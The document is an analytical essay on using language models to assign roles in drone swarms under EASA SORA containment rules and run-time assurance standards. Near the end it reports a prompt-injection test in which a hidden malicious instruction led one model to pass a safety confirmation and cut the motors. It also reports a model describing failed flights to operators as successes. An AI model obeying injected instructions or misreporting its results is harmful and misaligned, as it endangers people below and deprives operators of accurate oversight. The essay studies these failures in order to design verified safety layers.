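Published work has not gone much further than this. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 papers and 56 open-source projects that combined drones with language models. Only 5.4% of the papers and 10.7% of the projects built the model into the drone's own flight control. The 52 developers surveyed for the paper rated planning for several drones the least mature of nine uses of language models in drones, at 2.40 out of 5. By the paper's percentages, only four of the 52 had fully deployed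 a drone project with a language model in it.

### Ten runs from the same starting point

Iannoli and colleagues provide the most useful figures on how reliably a model can run a swarm. They tested six language models on four missions with ten simulated drones. Each model flew each mission ten times from identical starting conditions, so any variation between those runs came from the model. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

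| Model | Covering an area, with a planning tool | Covering an area, without the tool | Forming a star | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Marginal | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Success rates on the first two missions are not comparable because the criteria for success differed. Both missions ruled out collisions, but with the planning tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without the tool, only one drone had to take off and later land inside the area. This is partly why GPT 5.2 scored 20% with the tool and 100% without it. With the tool, it often got its drones to the right places but failed to land them all and shut them down.

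The star formation was deliberately difficult. The software assigned drones to distant places in the star, so that their paths were likely to cross, and the places were only 5 metres apart. GPT 5.2 had three collisions in its ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two.

The irrigation mission shows a different weakness. Drones had to collect readings from four sensors, and the model had to turn on the water if average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30 degrees. A programmer could write that rule in one line. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of their runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT 5.2 tended to water when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to water when it should have.

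All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since, so these percentages probably understate what a current model would achieve. But a rate of 60% on the star formation means that the same model, with the same drones and instructions, succeeded six times and failed four, so an authority would learn little from watching one successful demonstration.

*SkySim* (2026) reports a better result from using a language model only to calculate where each drone should be in a formation, while a conventional controller flies the drones there. In simulations with 3, 10 and 30 drones, the model got the coordinates right every time, and no drones collided. It took about 50 seconds to plan for 30 drones. The task was easier than the deliberately awkward star, but the model probably also did better because it did not have to manage the flight.

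### Four things that people call unpredictable

When engineers call a language model unpredictable, they may mean that it gives different answers to the same question, that nobody can test every question, that a small change in wording alters the answer, or that several models exchanging messages behave in ways none of them would alone. These problems have different causes, and a company can fix some of them.

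#### Random sampling and numerical variation

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of an option with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "relay" scores 2 and "search" scores 1, and ignore all other options. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "relay" 73% of the time and "search" 27%. At 0.5, it picks "relay" 88% of the time. At zero, it always picks the option with the highest score, which here is "relay".

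Even then, a little variation can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. A busy server may group its calculations differently from one moment to the next, and if two options have nearly equal scores, the rounding can determine which one the model chooses.

The company can remove nearly all of this variation by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed (the starting number for the random draws), and by running an unchanging copy of the model on its own computer with software that always adds numbers in the same order. It has much less control over a model it rents over the internet, which the provider may also replace with a newer version.

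*Dynamic Self-Organization and Safe Navigation for Hierarchical Embodied Swarms* (2026) describes a simulated swarm that tightly restricts the language model's choices. The model runs on a local computer at temperature zero and may answer only "split", "merge" or "keep", which leaves the swarm as it is. Conventional software blocks any split or merger that isn't feasible and defaults to "keep" if it can't interpret the answer. These restrictions make the system much easier to check, but not necessarily effective. In the hardest test, a series of narrow gaps, the language model raised the success rate from zero to only 10%.

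Repeatability is useful because investigators can replay an incident and get the same decision. But a repeatable model can also make the same mistake every time, and someone first has to find the situation that triggers it.

#### Too many situations to test

A closed list of roles limits what the model can decide. If each of the eight drones must be a searcher, a relay or a leader, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible assignments. The company could list them all in a spreadsheet and cross out the bad ones, such as those with no relay or with three leaders. But nobody can list in advance which assignment the model will choose in each situation.

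Suppose, very roughly, that each drone can be in any of 100 places and have any of 10 battery levels. One drone then has 1,000 possible states, and eight drones together have 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take about 32 billion years. The count leaves out the weather, the radio links, what the cameras detect and anything the crew types.

Conventional software also faces too many situations to test one by one. But if a programmer writes the rule "the drone nearest the van with at least half its battery left becomes the relay", an inspector can read it and work out what it does in all 10²⁴ cases. A language model has no such rule to read. The company can measure how often the model chooses badly in a sample of situations, but it can't be sure about the rest. This problem would remain even if a fixed seed and zero temperature made the model always give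 the same answer to the same prompt.

The company can reduce the number of possible inputs by giving the model less detail, for example "battery low" or "battery sufficient" instead of a percentage. With few enough inputs, the company could test every combination. But it could then store the model's answers in a table and fly the swarm without the model.

#### Small changes in wording

Two descriptions of the same situation can lead to different decisions. Lou and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing AeroWeaver's mission text, reversing the order of its sentences, or adding irrelevant report data. All three changes lowered the scores, and the irrelevant data lowered them most. This matters for a working swarm, whose prompts could easily fill up with status messages irrelevant to the next decision.

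A fixed template removes much of the variation. Software writes the same sentences in the same order and fills in only the numbers, so nobody can accidentally rephrase the question. RALLY's prompts work this way. The company could also keep status messages out of the prompt unless the decision requires them.

However, the numbers are also part of the text the model reads. A model might keep a drone as relay at 31% battery, release it at 30% and keep it again at 29%, so tests at 29% and 31% do not settle what happens at 30%. Such tests would reveal much more about a threshold set by a programmer, because the answer would change only once. If the crew can type requests in their own words, which is one of the main attractions of using a language model, no template can remove the variation in what they type.

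#### Group behaviour from exchanged messages

When each drone has its own model, one model's output becomes part of another's input. Suppose two searchers lose contact with the relay. Each model receives the report "no relay nearby" and makes its drone a relay. In the next round, each receives the report "another relay nearby" and sends its drone back to searching, so there is again no relay. The two drones could keep switching until their batteries ran low, even though neither model's choices were random or unreasonable, and testing a single drone would never reveal the problem.

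Forbidding messages would make the swarm perform worse. When Lou and colleagues removed the coordination reports between drones, performance fell on all nine test tasks. On five of them, it fell further than when they removed either of the other two components they tested. On a task in which drones had to reach a goal without revealing it to an opponent, the relative score fell from 1 to 0.605.

The company can avoid loops between models by having one model assign every role, as in the fawn search, but the swarm may then perform less well. In the AeroWeaver tests, a single central planner scored lower than the distributed system on every task. The central planner also lacked AeroWeaver's memory of past rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from centralisation. Some feedback remains even with one model, because its orders change where the drones go, which changes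 the reports it receives next. For eight drones looking for fawns, a somewhat less efficient search would probably be worth accepting to make the swarm easier to analyse.

### A harmless surprise and a dangerous one

An unexpected role switch need not be unsafe. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, the language model proposed that drone 6 become a Commander, and the role network made it a Coordinator instead. The drone's destination stayed exactly the same. In another simulated mission, drone 7 suddenly changed direction and drew the pursuer away from its teammates, which helped them reach their targets. (The simulator had no road or village for it to stray over.)

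Suppose the fawn company's model makes a searcher the new leader and sends the old leader back to search. The crew didn't expect this, because the old leader was doing well. But both drones remain in the flight geography, they fly at different heights, and all eight drones still have a radio link to the van. The crew can halt them all, so the operation stays in control, and the worst likely result is a few wasted minutes.

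A change of relay can go much worse. Suppose that drone 7 is relaying radio traffic for drones 4, 5 and 6, which are searching behind a wood and can't reach the van directly. Its battery is getting low, so the model tells drone 2 to take over. Drone 2 is 400 metres from the relay position and needs 40 seconds to get there at 10 metres per second. Its autopilot accepts the order at once and returns "success". The model treats this as confirmation that drone 2 has arrived, and two seconds later it sends drone 7 home. For more than half a minute, nobody in the van can reach the three drones behind the wood.

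Ramos Silva and Burke observed this kind of confusion repeatedly. In the largest group of failures in their tests (20 flights), the software returned "success" when the drone accepted a movement command, and the model issued its next command without checking whether the drone had arrived. The crew shouldn't rely on the model to report the problem either, because it reported 62 of 124 failed flights to the operator as successes.

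The outcome depends on the company's preparations. If drones 4, 5 and 6 automatically return at separate heights when they lose contact, the company has a working contingency procedure, and the operation may still be in control. If all three fly straight home at the same height, their paths may cross while the crew has no way to stop them, and a collision would be a loss of control.

Both switches look alike in a log, since in each case one drone gives up a role and another takes it on. A closed list of roles would allow both. To prevent the dangerous switch, the company needs a rule about the handover, for example that the old relay must stay where it is until the new one has relayed a test message from each drone behind the wood. Ordinary software under the model could enforce that rule without predicting when the model would select a new relay.

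## The case that limiting where the drones can fly is enough

The fawn company could argue that its authority doesn't need to know how the language model chooses roles. If something other than the model prevents the drones from leaving a few fields where hardly anyone walks, even a bad order will probably just crash a drone in the grass. On this view, SORA can already approve the swarm at SAIL II, and the model's unpredictability mostly makes the search less efficient.

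### What EASA already allows

SORA's design supports the argument. EASA writes that the method sets safety objectives rather than prescriptive requirements, so a company may meet them with any technology that works. Because the flight geography may be one large volume, the company also does not have to list the role switches or the resulting routes.

EASA also explicitly allows autonomous drones in the specific category, though not in the open category. Its *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an autonomous drone as one that uses AI to fly safely without a pilot's intervention, even in unforeseen emergencies. EASA says that for the specific category, the regulation includes a tool "flexible enough" to verify the requirements, presumably the operational risk assessment. The fawn company is arguably asking for less autonomy than this, because its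 crew can still halt the drones.

That answer dates from 2020 and concerns AI in drones generally, not language models or swarms, so the claim that containment is enough for the fawn search is an interpretation of EASA's text. EASA also wrote that autonomous drones need more verification than the open category can provide, which suggests that it did not mean to leave the AI unchecked.

SORA's safety objective 5, on safe and reliable design, normally requires no proof at SAIL II, but EASA adds a note about novel or complex features with which the designer has very little operational experience. If the designer or the authority identifies such a feature, the designer should make sure that the design minimises hazards when a probable failure occurs. The designer shows this with a statement of compliance and a simple written justification, including functional diagrams and a description of how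 the system works. An authority would probably apply this note to a language model that assigns roles. The company would then have to write the justification, but it would not need an EASA design verification report.

Objective 4 concerns building essential components to a recognised airworthiness standard. EASA comments that the authority may accept a design that does not meet such standards for experimental flights that investigate new technical solutions. The fawn company doesn't need this exception, because objective 4 applies only from SAIL IV upwards. The comment still helps its case a little, because it shows that EASA is willing to let authorities allow for experiments even at the higher levels. EASA makes a similar allowance for radio links at SAIL II so that designers can experiment with new solutions.

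### How much containment SORA requires

None of this would help the company if a drone could fly off towards a town. Step 8 of SORA, which was Step 9 before version 2.5, deals with that danger. According to Unmanned Airspace, JARUS moved the step ahead of the safety objectives in that version and relaxed some of the containment requirements.

The operator first works out how far a runaway drone might get. EASA uses the distance the drone would cover beyond the operational volume in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in three minutes, so the fawn company has to use the 5-kilometre minimum.

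The operator then calculates the average population density between the edge of the ground risk buffer and that outer limit. SORA uses the average here, though not in the ground risk score, because EASA assumes a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. The operator also needs a procedure to identify large outdoor gatherings within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. Drones weighing less than 250 grams are exempt from these calculations and need only low containment.

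For drones up to 1 metre across and no faster than 25 metres per second, the required robustness is as follows.

| What surrounds the operation | SAIL I and II | SAIL III | SAIL IV to VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 people per km² on average, and no gathering above 40,000 | Low | Low | Low |
| A higher average density, or a gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 | Medium | Low | Low |
| A gathering above 400,000 | High | Medium | Low |

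The requirement falls as the SAIL rises because an operation at a higher SAIL should go out of control less often to begin with.

The fawn search needs only low containment. Several million people would have to live within 5 kilometres of the fields for the average to reach the limit of 50,000 per square kilometre. The limits are tighter for larger drones. At SAIL II, a drone between 1 and 3 metres across qualifies for low containment only if the average is below 5,000, even where roofs would protect most people. The fawn company would need medium containment if, for example, a festival with 60,000 visitors took place beside the fields.

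The assumption of a random direction fits a compass failure better than a bad order from the model. Suppose the model's prompt includes the coordinates of the village where the crew meets. If the model outputs those coordinates in place of a search area's, the drone will fly straight to the village, where the population density is far above average.

### The four containment criteria

EASA divides containment into four criteria.

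| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staying in the operational volume | No probable single failure leads outside, or less than one exit per 1,000 flight hours (10⁻³ per hour) | Same as low | No remote single failure leads outside, or less than one exit per 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) |
| 2. Ending the flight after an exit | Immediate termination, through procedures, equipment or both | Same as low | Same as low |
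| 3. Size of the ground risk buffer | Normally at least as wide as the operational volume is high | Must also allow for probable failures, weather, delays and how the drone behaves during termination | Same as medium |
| 4. Staying in the buffer | No requirement | No single failure leads outside, and software whose errors could directly lead outside follows a recognised standard | Same as medium |

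A probable failure is one that EASA expects to happen at least once in the life of the item. A remote failure is unlikely in the life of any one drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type. Both categories include failures of outside systems that support the flight, such as satellite navigation.

For low containment, the applicant declares that it meets the requirements. To support the declaration, the designer writes a simple justification and tests any equipment for ending the flight, and the operator tests its emergency procedures. Medium containment requires supporting evidence, such as tests, analysis or simulation.

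The third criterion is called the 1:1 principle. If the fawn company's operational volume is 100 metres high, the buffer must extend at least 100 metres beyond it on every side. An authority may ask for a different calculation for aircraft that glide or carry parachutes. An operator of multirotors may be able to justify a narrower buffer by calculating how the drone falls.

Whether a 100-metre buffer is enough depends on the drone's speed. A drone whose motors stop at a height of 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. At a search speed of 10 metres per second, it travels 45 metres sideways as it falls, which leaves the crew about 5.5 seconds to notice that it has entered the buffer and cut the motors. At 25 metres per second, it travels 113 metres as it falls, so it lands beyond the buffer even if the crew cuts the motors instantly. Low containment does not explicitly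 require the company to allow for delays, but a company whose crew must watch eight drones at once would be wise to do so.

The company cannot draw an enormous volume just to keep the model's mistakes inside it. EASA tells operators not to change what counts as adjacent ground by including areas they don't intend to use. A larger volume might also include a farmhouse and raise the ground risk score.

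In open country, SORA's ground risk formula supports the company's case. Suppose a drone leaves the operational volume once in 1,000 flight hours and always crashes beyond the buffer because nothing ends the flight. If 50 people per square kilometre live there, the formula gives roughly one death per three million flight hours, which is within the target of one per million.

The margin disappears next to a dense city. At 50,000 people per square kilometre, with nine in ten under a roof, about one crash in 30 would kill somebody. To meet the target, the company would have to stop about 97% of escaping drones before they left the buffer. SORA would still require only low containment up to that density, so the company could rely on a crew member pressing a button.

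### An independent way to end the flight

The company would have a much better case if each drone carried a flight termination system that worked independently of the normal controls. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) explains how to build and test one. EASA wrote it for an earlier version of the containment rules but still refers to it in SORA 2.5 as a way to show medium containment. At SAIL II or below, the authority may accept the company's own declaration that the system complies.

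The termination system has to be separate from the drone's flight controls. If the crew triggers it by radio, it needs its own transmitter on the ground, its own receiver on the drone and a different frequency band. If it triggers automatically, it needs its own source of position data, although a second satellite receiver of the same type is enough. The termination system may share the drone's battery, since a drone that loses power still falls inside the volume or the buffer.

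The system has to activate at least 10 times on a bench, 10 more after installation and 20 in flight, all without failure. If it fails, the company has to find the cause and start again from the bench tests. Drones under 900 grams can normally skip the flight tests. Forty successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of 7%. But the company also has to trigger the system as many times as it expects to over the system's life, including routine checks before flying, which could add several hundred activations.

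EASA then makes a short calculation for SAIL II:

1. The operation goes out of control less than once in 100 flight hours (10⁻²).
2. At most one in ten of those events takes a drone out of the operational volume, which gives less than one exit in 1,000 hours (10⁻³).
3. The termination system fails less than 1% of the time, so a drone leaves the buffer less than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵).

(EASA states the 1% as a failure rate per flight hour but uses it here as the chance that the system fails when needed.)

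Under the requirements, no single failure and no badly developed software should take a drone outside the buffer. EASA considers both requirements met if the termination system is separate from the rest of the drone. This is the most valuable part of the document for the fawn company, because the company would not have to show that anyone developed the language model to a recognised standard. If the model sends a drone towards the village, the termination system cuts the motors at the boundary, whatever caused the model to do so.

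Some commenters on the draft disagreed about how strict it should be. In EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, COIAE, the Spanish professional body for aeronautical engineers, wanted a competent third party to verify the stricter form of containment. Azur Drones, a French manufacturer, thought EASA had no evidence from approved operations that the extra restrictions were necessary. EASA replied to COIAE that it had deliberately kept the method simple enough for a declaration, and that designers could still apply for verification. Designers can also show by analysis that no single failure leads outside the buffer, but they can't use a declaration under this document to do so. A European standard for flight termination may eventually provide another route. The Slovenian standards body SIST's *Aerospace series* (2026) lists a formal vote on it for April 2026.

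Role switching creates a problem not mentioned in EASA's document. Suppose the crew's termination signal reaches the drones behind the wood through drone 7, the radio relay. If the model sends drone 7 home too early, the crew can no longer terminate those flights, just when it may need to. The termination signal is therefore not independent of the model, because it depends on the model's choice of relay. The company would have to use a radio that reaches every drone directly, or have each drone's termination system trigger automatically at the boundary.

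### When the model works as built

The containment criteria deal mainly with failures. EASA defines a failure narrowly, as an occurrence after which a component "can no longer function as intended". It does not count errors as failures, though errors may cause them.

If the computer running the language model crashes and the drones stop receiving orders, that is a failure. But suppose the model runs normally and sends drone 3 to a field across the road, outside the operational volume. The order is in the right format and the autopilot carries it out accurately, so arguably every component has worked as built. The company might then declare that no probable single failure would take a drone outside the volume, even if the model gives an order like this every week.

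An authority would have grounds to object that the bad order is a failure. EASA's glossary also counts a malfunction as a failure, and it defines a malfunction as a condition in which the operation is outside specified limits. A drone on the wrong side of the road seems to meet that definition. Whether the order is a failure also depends on what the designer specifies as the model's intended function. If that function is to give each drone a valid task, the model has functioned as intended, but if the task must also be inside the operational volume, it has not, and the bad order is a failure. The authority should insist on the stricter description, because otherwise the company could avoid a finding of failure by choosing the looser one.

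The note on novel designs at SAIL II has the same weakness, since it also refers to probable failures. The model would be a box in the functional diagram between the drones' reports and their orders. The designer could explain what happens if the box returns nothing or a nonexistent role, but not which valid role it will return in every situation.

#### Counting exits instead

The numerical version of the first criterion avoids the argument about definitions. It limits a drone's exits from the operational volume to fewer than one per 1,000 flight hours. EASA calls such an exit a "failure condition" but doesn't specify its cause, so exits caused by bad orders should count.

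However, the company may instead choose the version of the requirement about single failures. If it chooses the one that limits the rate of exits, it needs a basis for the rate it claims. Showing that rate by flying, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 flight hours without an exit. Low containment doesn't require a flight demonstration, and the company might instead use EASA's assumption that at most one loss of control in ten takes a drone out of the volume.

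That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary drone, which often fails by losing power and falling. It is less convincing for a language model, because a common mistake may be to send a working drone to the wrong place. If half of all losses of control at SAIL II were of this kind, drones would leave the volume up to five times in 1,000 hours instead of the permitted once. With the termination system included, they would leave the buffer up to five times in 100,000 hours instead of once.

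The company can reduce the number of exits with geo-caging, an automatic function that helps keep a drone inside a set volume. If the autopilot stops the drone at the boundary, a bad destination won't take it outside unless the geo-caging also fails. How reliable the geo-caging must be still depends on how often the model orders a drone out of the volume. To meet the limit of one exit in 1,000 flight hours, geo-caging can fail at most once in 100 such orders if the model gives one every ten flight hours, and at most once in 1,000 if the model gives one every hour.

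#### The software requirement

The fourth criterion is the only one that directly addresses software errors. If a development error could directly lead a drone outside the buffer, the software should follow an industry standard or a method that the authority recognises. This probably won't make the company examine its model, although it sounds as if it would.

The farmland operation needs only low containment, and the software requirement does not apply at that level. EASA's 2022 document explains that a separate termination system satisfies the requirement at medium or high containment, because an error in the model alone can then no longer take the drone out of the buffer. It is also unclear whether a bad choice by the model is a development error. A programmer who types the wrong coordinates has clearly made one, but a trained model can choose badly even if nobody can point to a mistake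 in how its developers built it.

This hardly matters for people beyond the buffer as long as the termination system works, because they are safe from a drone that falls at the boundary, whether a failure or an error sent it there. The company's argument is therefore strong for the neighbours, but it depends on the separate equipment, which low containment does not require.

### People inside the volume

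Containment does not protect a walker on a footpath through the fields, because a drone can fall on her without leaving the area the company specified. Ending the flight can increase the danger, since a drone whose motors stop will fall on whatever is below.

Suppose the model sends two drones to the same point at the same height once in every 20 hours of swarm flight, and both crash into the grass. No drone has left the volume, so containment has not failed. But the eight drones have together flown 160 flight hours, and two of them have gone out of control. That is one loss of control per 80 flight hours, while SAIL II requires fewer than one per 100. Such collisions are plausible, since some occurred in the star-formation tests by Iannoli and colleagues.

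SORA relies on its operational safety objectives to keep losses of control rare inside the volume. At SAIL II, most of the objectives that require proof concern the operator, the crew, maintenance and procedures. The company must show at medium robustness that its contingency and emergency procedures work, for example with flight tests or a valid simulation. A tested command to halt all eight drones would protect the walker if the crew noticed the danger in time. But the company would not have to prove anything about the model itself beyond the written explanation in EASA's note on novel designs.

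The company could reply that the fields are almost empty. With 50 people per square kilometre, one loss of control in 80 hours would lead to about four deaths per million flight hours, compared with three at the rate SAIL II allows. The difference is small, but containment does not limit how large it could become. If the model made a drone crash once in ten flight hours, there would be more than 30 deaths per million flight hours, even if every drone stayed inside the boundary.

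The argument for containment is strongest where there are no bystanders, for example if the company could close the footpath and make the fields and the buffer a controlled ground area. The company would still have to keep the drones away from low-flying aircraft. If the footpath stays open, the company also needs a way to stop the model's orders from causing crashes inside the fields.

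## The case for a verified safety layer around the model

To prevent crashes inside the fields, the company could put a layer of ordinary software between the language model and the drones. It would treat the model as untrusted, make no safety claim for it, and verify only the layer, which would check every order and could overrule it. Ramos Silva and Burke take this view, calling the model an "untrusted commander". Aviation engineers already use the same idea, called run-time assurance, for other software too complicated to verify.

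### Simplex and the ASTM standard

An early form of run-time assurance was the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, summarise Sha's idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The system has two controllers, a complicated one that performs well but can't be fully verified, and another that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The complicated controller runs the system until it gets close to a dangerous state, and then the simple one takes over.

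ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269 for short, develops this into a set of requirements for aircraft. ASTM is an American standards organisation. Its standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with four components that the designer has to verify:

1. The input manager checks incoming data, for example by discarding impossible values and comparing related measurements.
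2. The safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both, and decides which controller should be in charge.
3. The switch passes on the output of that controller and no other.
4. The recovery function is the simpler controller, which keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

The designer also sets an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross and an inner trigger threshold at which the recovery function takes over. The gap between them must allow time to notice the problem, switch controllers and recover. The monitor can hand control back once the complex function is behaving acceptably again.

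ASTM's example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. Here the complex function is the pilot, who may become disoriented or pass out. The system intervenes only when a crash is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot, so nobody has to prove that the pilot will never make a mistake.

The protection has limits, which the standard expresses as a formula:

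coverage = (situations some monitor can recognise) ∩ (situations some recovery function can handle)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. A monitor that detects a low battery doesn't help over a lake if the only recovery function is to land immediately. F3269 requires designers to work out the coverage and not to use the system outside it.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, the four components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Adding a layer therefore doesn't lower the standard of proof the company has to meet. But the company can apply that standard to a small program with readable rules, which is much easier than applying it to a language model.

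### Whether EASA accepts the standard

The 2021 edition replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. EASA does not appear to have recognised it as a means of compliance with SORA. *D4.3 Final Report* (Ducci, 2024) describes a project for EASA that assessed 47 standards against more than 500 requirements in SORA and related drone rules. Only 19% of the requirements had a standard that fully covered them. The results were a starting point for EASA's own means of compliance, so even a favourable assessment would not have meant that EASA accepted a standard.

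According to Ramos Silva and Burke, EASA's draft guidance on artificial intelligence includes a similar oversight system for the highest level of automation, one that is independent of the AI, can constrain or override it, and alerts the operator. But EASA (2026) still called the document "Proposed Issue 03" in a paper for a conference that September. The fawn company can therefore present F3269 to its authority as established engineering practice, but it can't expect automatic acceptance.

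### A layer for role switches

F3269 describes the components of a safety layer but doesn't contain rules for a swarm, so the company would have to write its own. For example, the rules could give each drone one of four roles: searcher, relay, leader or returning (flying home to land). While all eight drones are working, there must be one leader, one relay and six searchers. This reduces the 6,561 possible assignments of the three working roles to 56 (eight choices of leader times seven of relay).

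A table then specifies which changes the layer permits.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Relay | Battery at least 50%, within 10 m of the relay point, and able to pass test messages to every drone that needs the relay |
| Searcher | Leader | Battery at least 40%, and in direct radio contact with the van |
| Relay | Searcher or returning | A new relay takes over in the same step |
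| Leader | Searcher or returning | A new leader takes over in the same step |
| Searcher | Returning | None |
| Leader or relay | The other of these two roles | Never in one step |
| Returning | Any other role | Only after landing and a battery change |

While all eight drones are working, any of the six searchers can replace the leader or the relay, so each of the 56 assignments allows 12 changes. A test program can try all 672 changes. The conditions on battery and position involve many more values, but an inspector can understand them by reading them.

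The layer also needs some rules about timing and movement:

- It accepts at most one role change a minute for the whole swarm, so that two drones can't keep swapping roles.
- A separation filter checks the drones' planned paths, and slows or stops any drone that would come too close to another.
- If the model's answer is late or malformed, the drones keep their roles. After a minute without a valid answer, the layer gives them all the default role, which is returning. The relay leaves last.

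Keeping exactly one leader is hard because radio messages can get lost. If the old leader never receives the order to step down, the swarm will have two. The company can prevent this by making the leader's role expire after five seconds unless the van renews it, and by waiting for it to expire before appointing a successor. This guarantees at most one leader, which is what matters for safety, but it leaves the swarm without a leader for a few seconds, during which the followers hover.

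The role checks can run on a computer in the van, but each drone needs its own separation filter and default role in case it loses contact. Every order also has to go through the layer, but in the system built by Ramos Silva and Burke, another program can bypass the checks by communicating directly with the autopilot.

### One rejected switch

In the dangerous handover described earlier, the model makes drone 2, which is 400 metres away, the relay and sends drone 7 home while three drones behind the wood still depend on it.

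The order is in the right format, and the last role change was four minutes ago. The table permits both changes in one step. Drone 2 has enough battery left, at 70%. But it is 400 metres from the relay point and the limit is 10 metres, so the layer rejects the switch. Drone 7 remains the relay, and drone 2 flies towards the relay point while still a searcher. The layer sends the model the reason for the rejection so that the model can reissue the order later.

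On its 40-second flight there at 10 metres per second, drone 2 meets drone 3 coming towards it at the same height and speed. Suppose it takes one second for the filter to notice the conflict and for the drones to start braking, and that they slow down by 4 metres per second every second. The distance at which the filter must act is then as follows:

- Each drone travels 10 metres before it starts to brake.
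- Each travels another 12.5 metres while braking (10² ÷ (2 × 4)), so the two together need 45 metres to stop.
- The company wants them to stay at least 5 metres apart.
- Each drone's reported position may be wrong by 3 metres, which adds 6 metres.

The total is 56 metres. In ASTM's terms, 56 metres is the trigger threshold and 5 metres is the bound.

The language model would be too slow to do this job. In the tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, the median response time was between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and individual response times had no upper limit. In 3.1 seconds, two drones approaching each other at 10 metres per second each would close a gap of 62 metres. The checks in the surrounding software typically took 0.12 milliseconds.

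Drone 2 waits 12 seconds for drone 3 to pass, continues to the relay point and exchanges test messages for five seconds. About a minute after first giving the order, the model repeats it and the layer accepts it. If drone 7 had 90 seconds before it had to head home, it leaves with about 30 seconds to spare. If drone 2 had started 1,200 metres away, it would have arrived too late, and the layer would have had to bring the three drones out from behind the wood before releasing drone 7.

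### Filters and guardrails in practice

*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choreograph drone shows and a filter to keep the drones apart. The model, GPT-4, receives the beats and chords of a song and plans movements to match. It either writes coordinates for each drone or picks from 12 preset motions, such as a wave or a spiral. The filter then repeatedly plans a short stretch of each drone's path, looking for a smooth route that reaches the requested positions on time, stays within speed and thrust limits, and avoids the safety zones around other drones. The filter changes the model's output only as much as necessary, whereas a Simplex switch replaces an untrusted controller's output completely.

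In simulation, the filter prevented collisions that the model's plans would have caused. It took an average of 2.9 milliseconds per drone for a swarm of 10 and 23.1 milliseconds for a swarm of 200. With 50 drones, fewer than 20% of the plans written as coordinates were usable, because the model made formatting errors or sent two drones to the same place. When the model chose from the list of motions and could correct its mistakes, 85% to 100% of its plans were usable, even for large swarms. The filter also had less to correct with the list, moving the paths of 20 drones by an average of 8 centimetres instead of 23. This is good evidence for giving the fawn company's model a short list of roles.

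Schuck and colleagues also flew up to 20 real drones, but they calculated the paths beforehand and tracked the drones with motion-capture cameras. An outdoor swarm would have less accurate position data and would have to run the filter during the flight. The researchers warn that the filter may fail to find a solution if the model's plan is physically impossible, so the fawn company would need a fallback, such as making the drones stop and hover.

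#### Safeguards that depend on the model

Ramos Silva and Burke compared two kinds of safeguard in simulation. They told the model to fly outside the permitted area in 110 trials. It declined in 48 of them, and the software blocked its commands in the other 62. The second safeguard was a confirmation step for dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. The software sent the model a warning and a one-time code, and carried out the command if the model returned the code. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the model's input, one model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials. (The simulated drones were on the ground at the time.)

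Instructions in the prompt have the same weakness. In Iannoli and colleagues' system, the prompt included an instruction to keep a minimum distance between drones, but some models still caused collisions in the star formation. If the company wants to make no safety claims about the model, no safeguard can depend on the model following instructions.

#### Checking whether an order makes sense

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding missing people that includes checks on orders that are physically safe but foolish. When a drone finds an object such as a hat, a language model judges whether it is relevant and suggests where to search next. Other software keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or waterways. A drone needs a person's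 permission to abandon a strategy that is clearly ahead, for example at 65%, but when several are nearly level, it may switch between them and just inform the operator.

This gives the drones the most freedom when the evidence is least clear. That is reasonable for choosing where to search, since no option is obviously better, but would be a bad rule for preventing collisions. For physical safety, the system has separate hard limits on height, distance and battery. It also uses "advocates" to check plans for safety, legal and ethical problems, but these are language models themselves and would need verifying before they could be part of an F3269 safety monitor.

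In one simulated search, seven drones found a lost girl beside a lake after the operator approved a change of strategy. The simulation shows how the checks work together, but it offers little evidence about flight safety because it left out collision avoidance and each step that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds.

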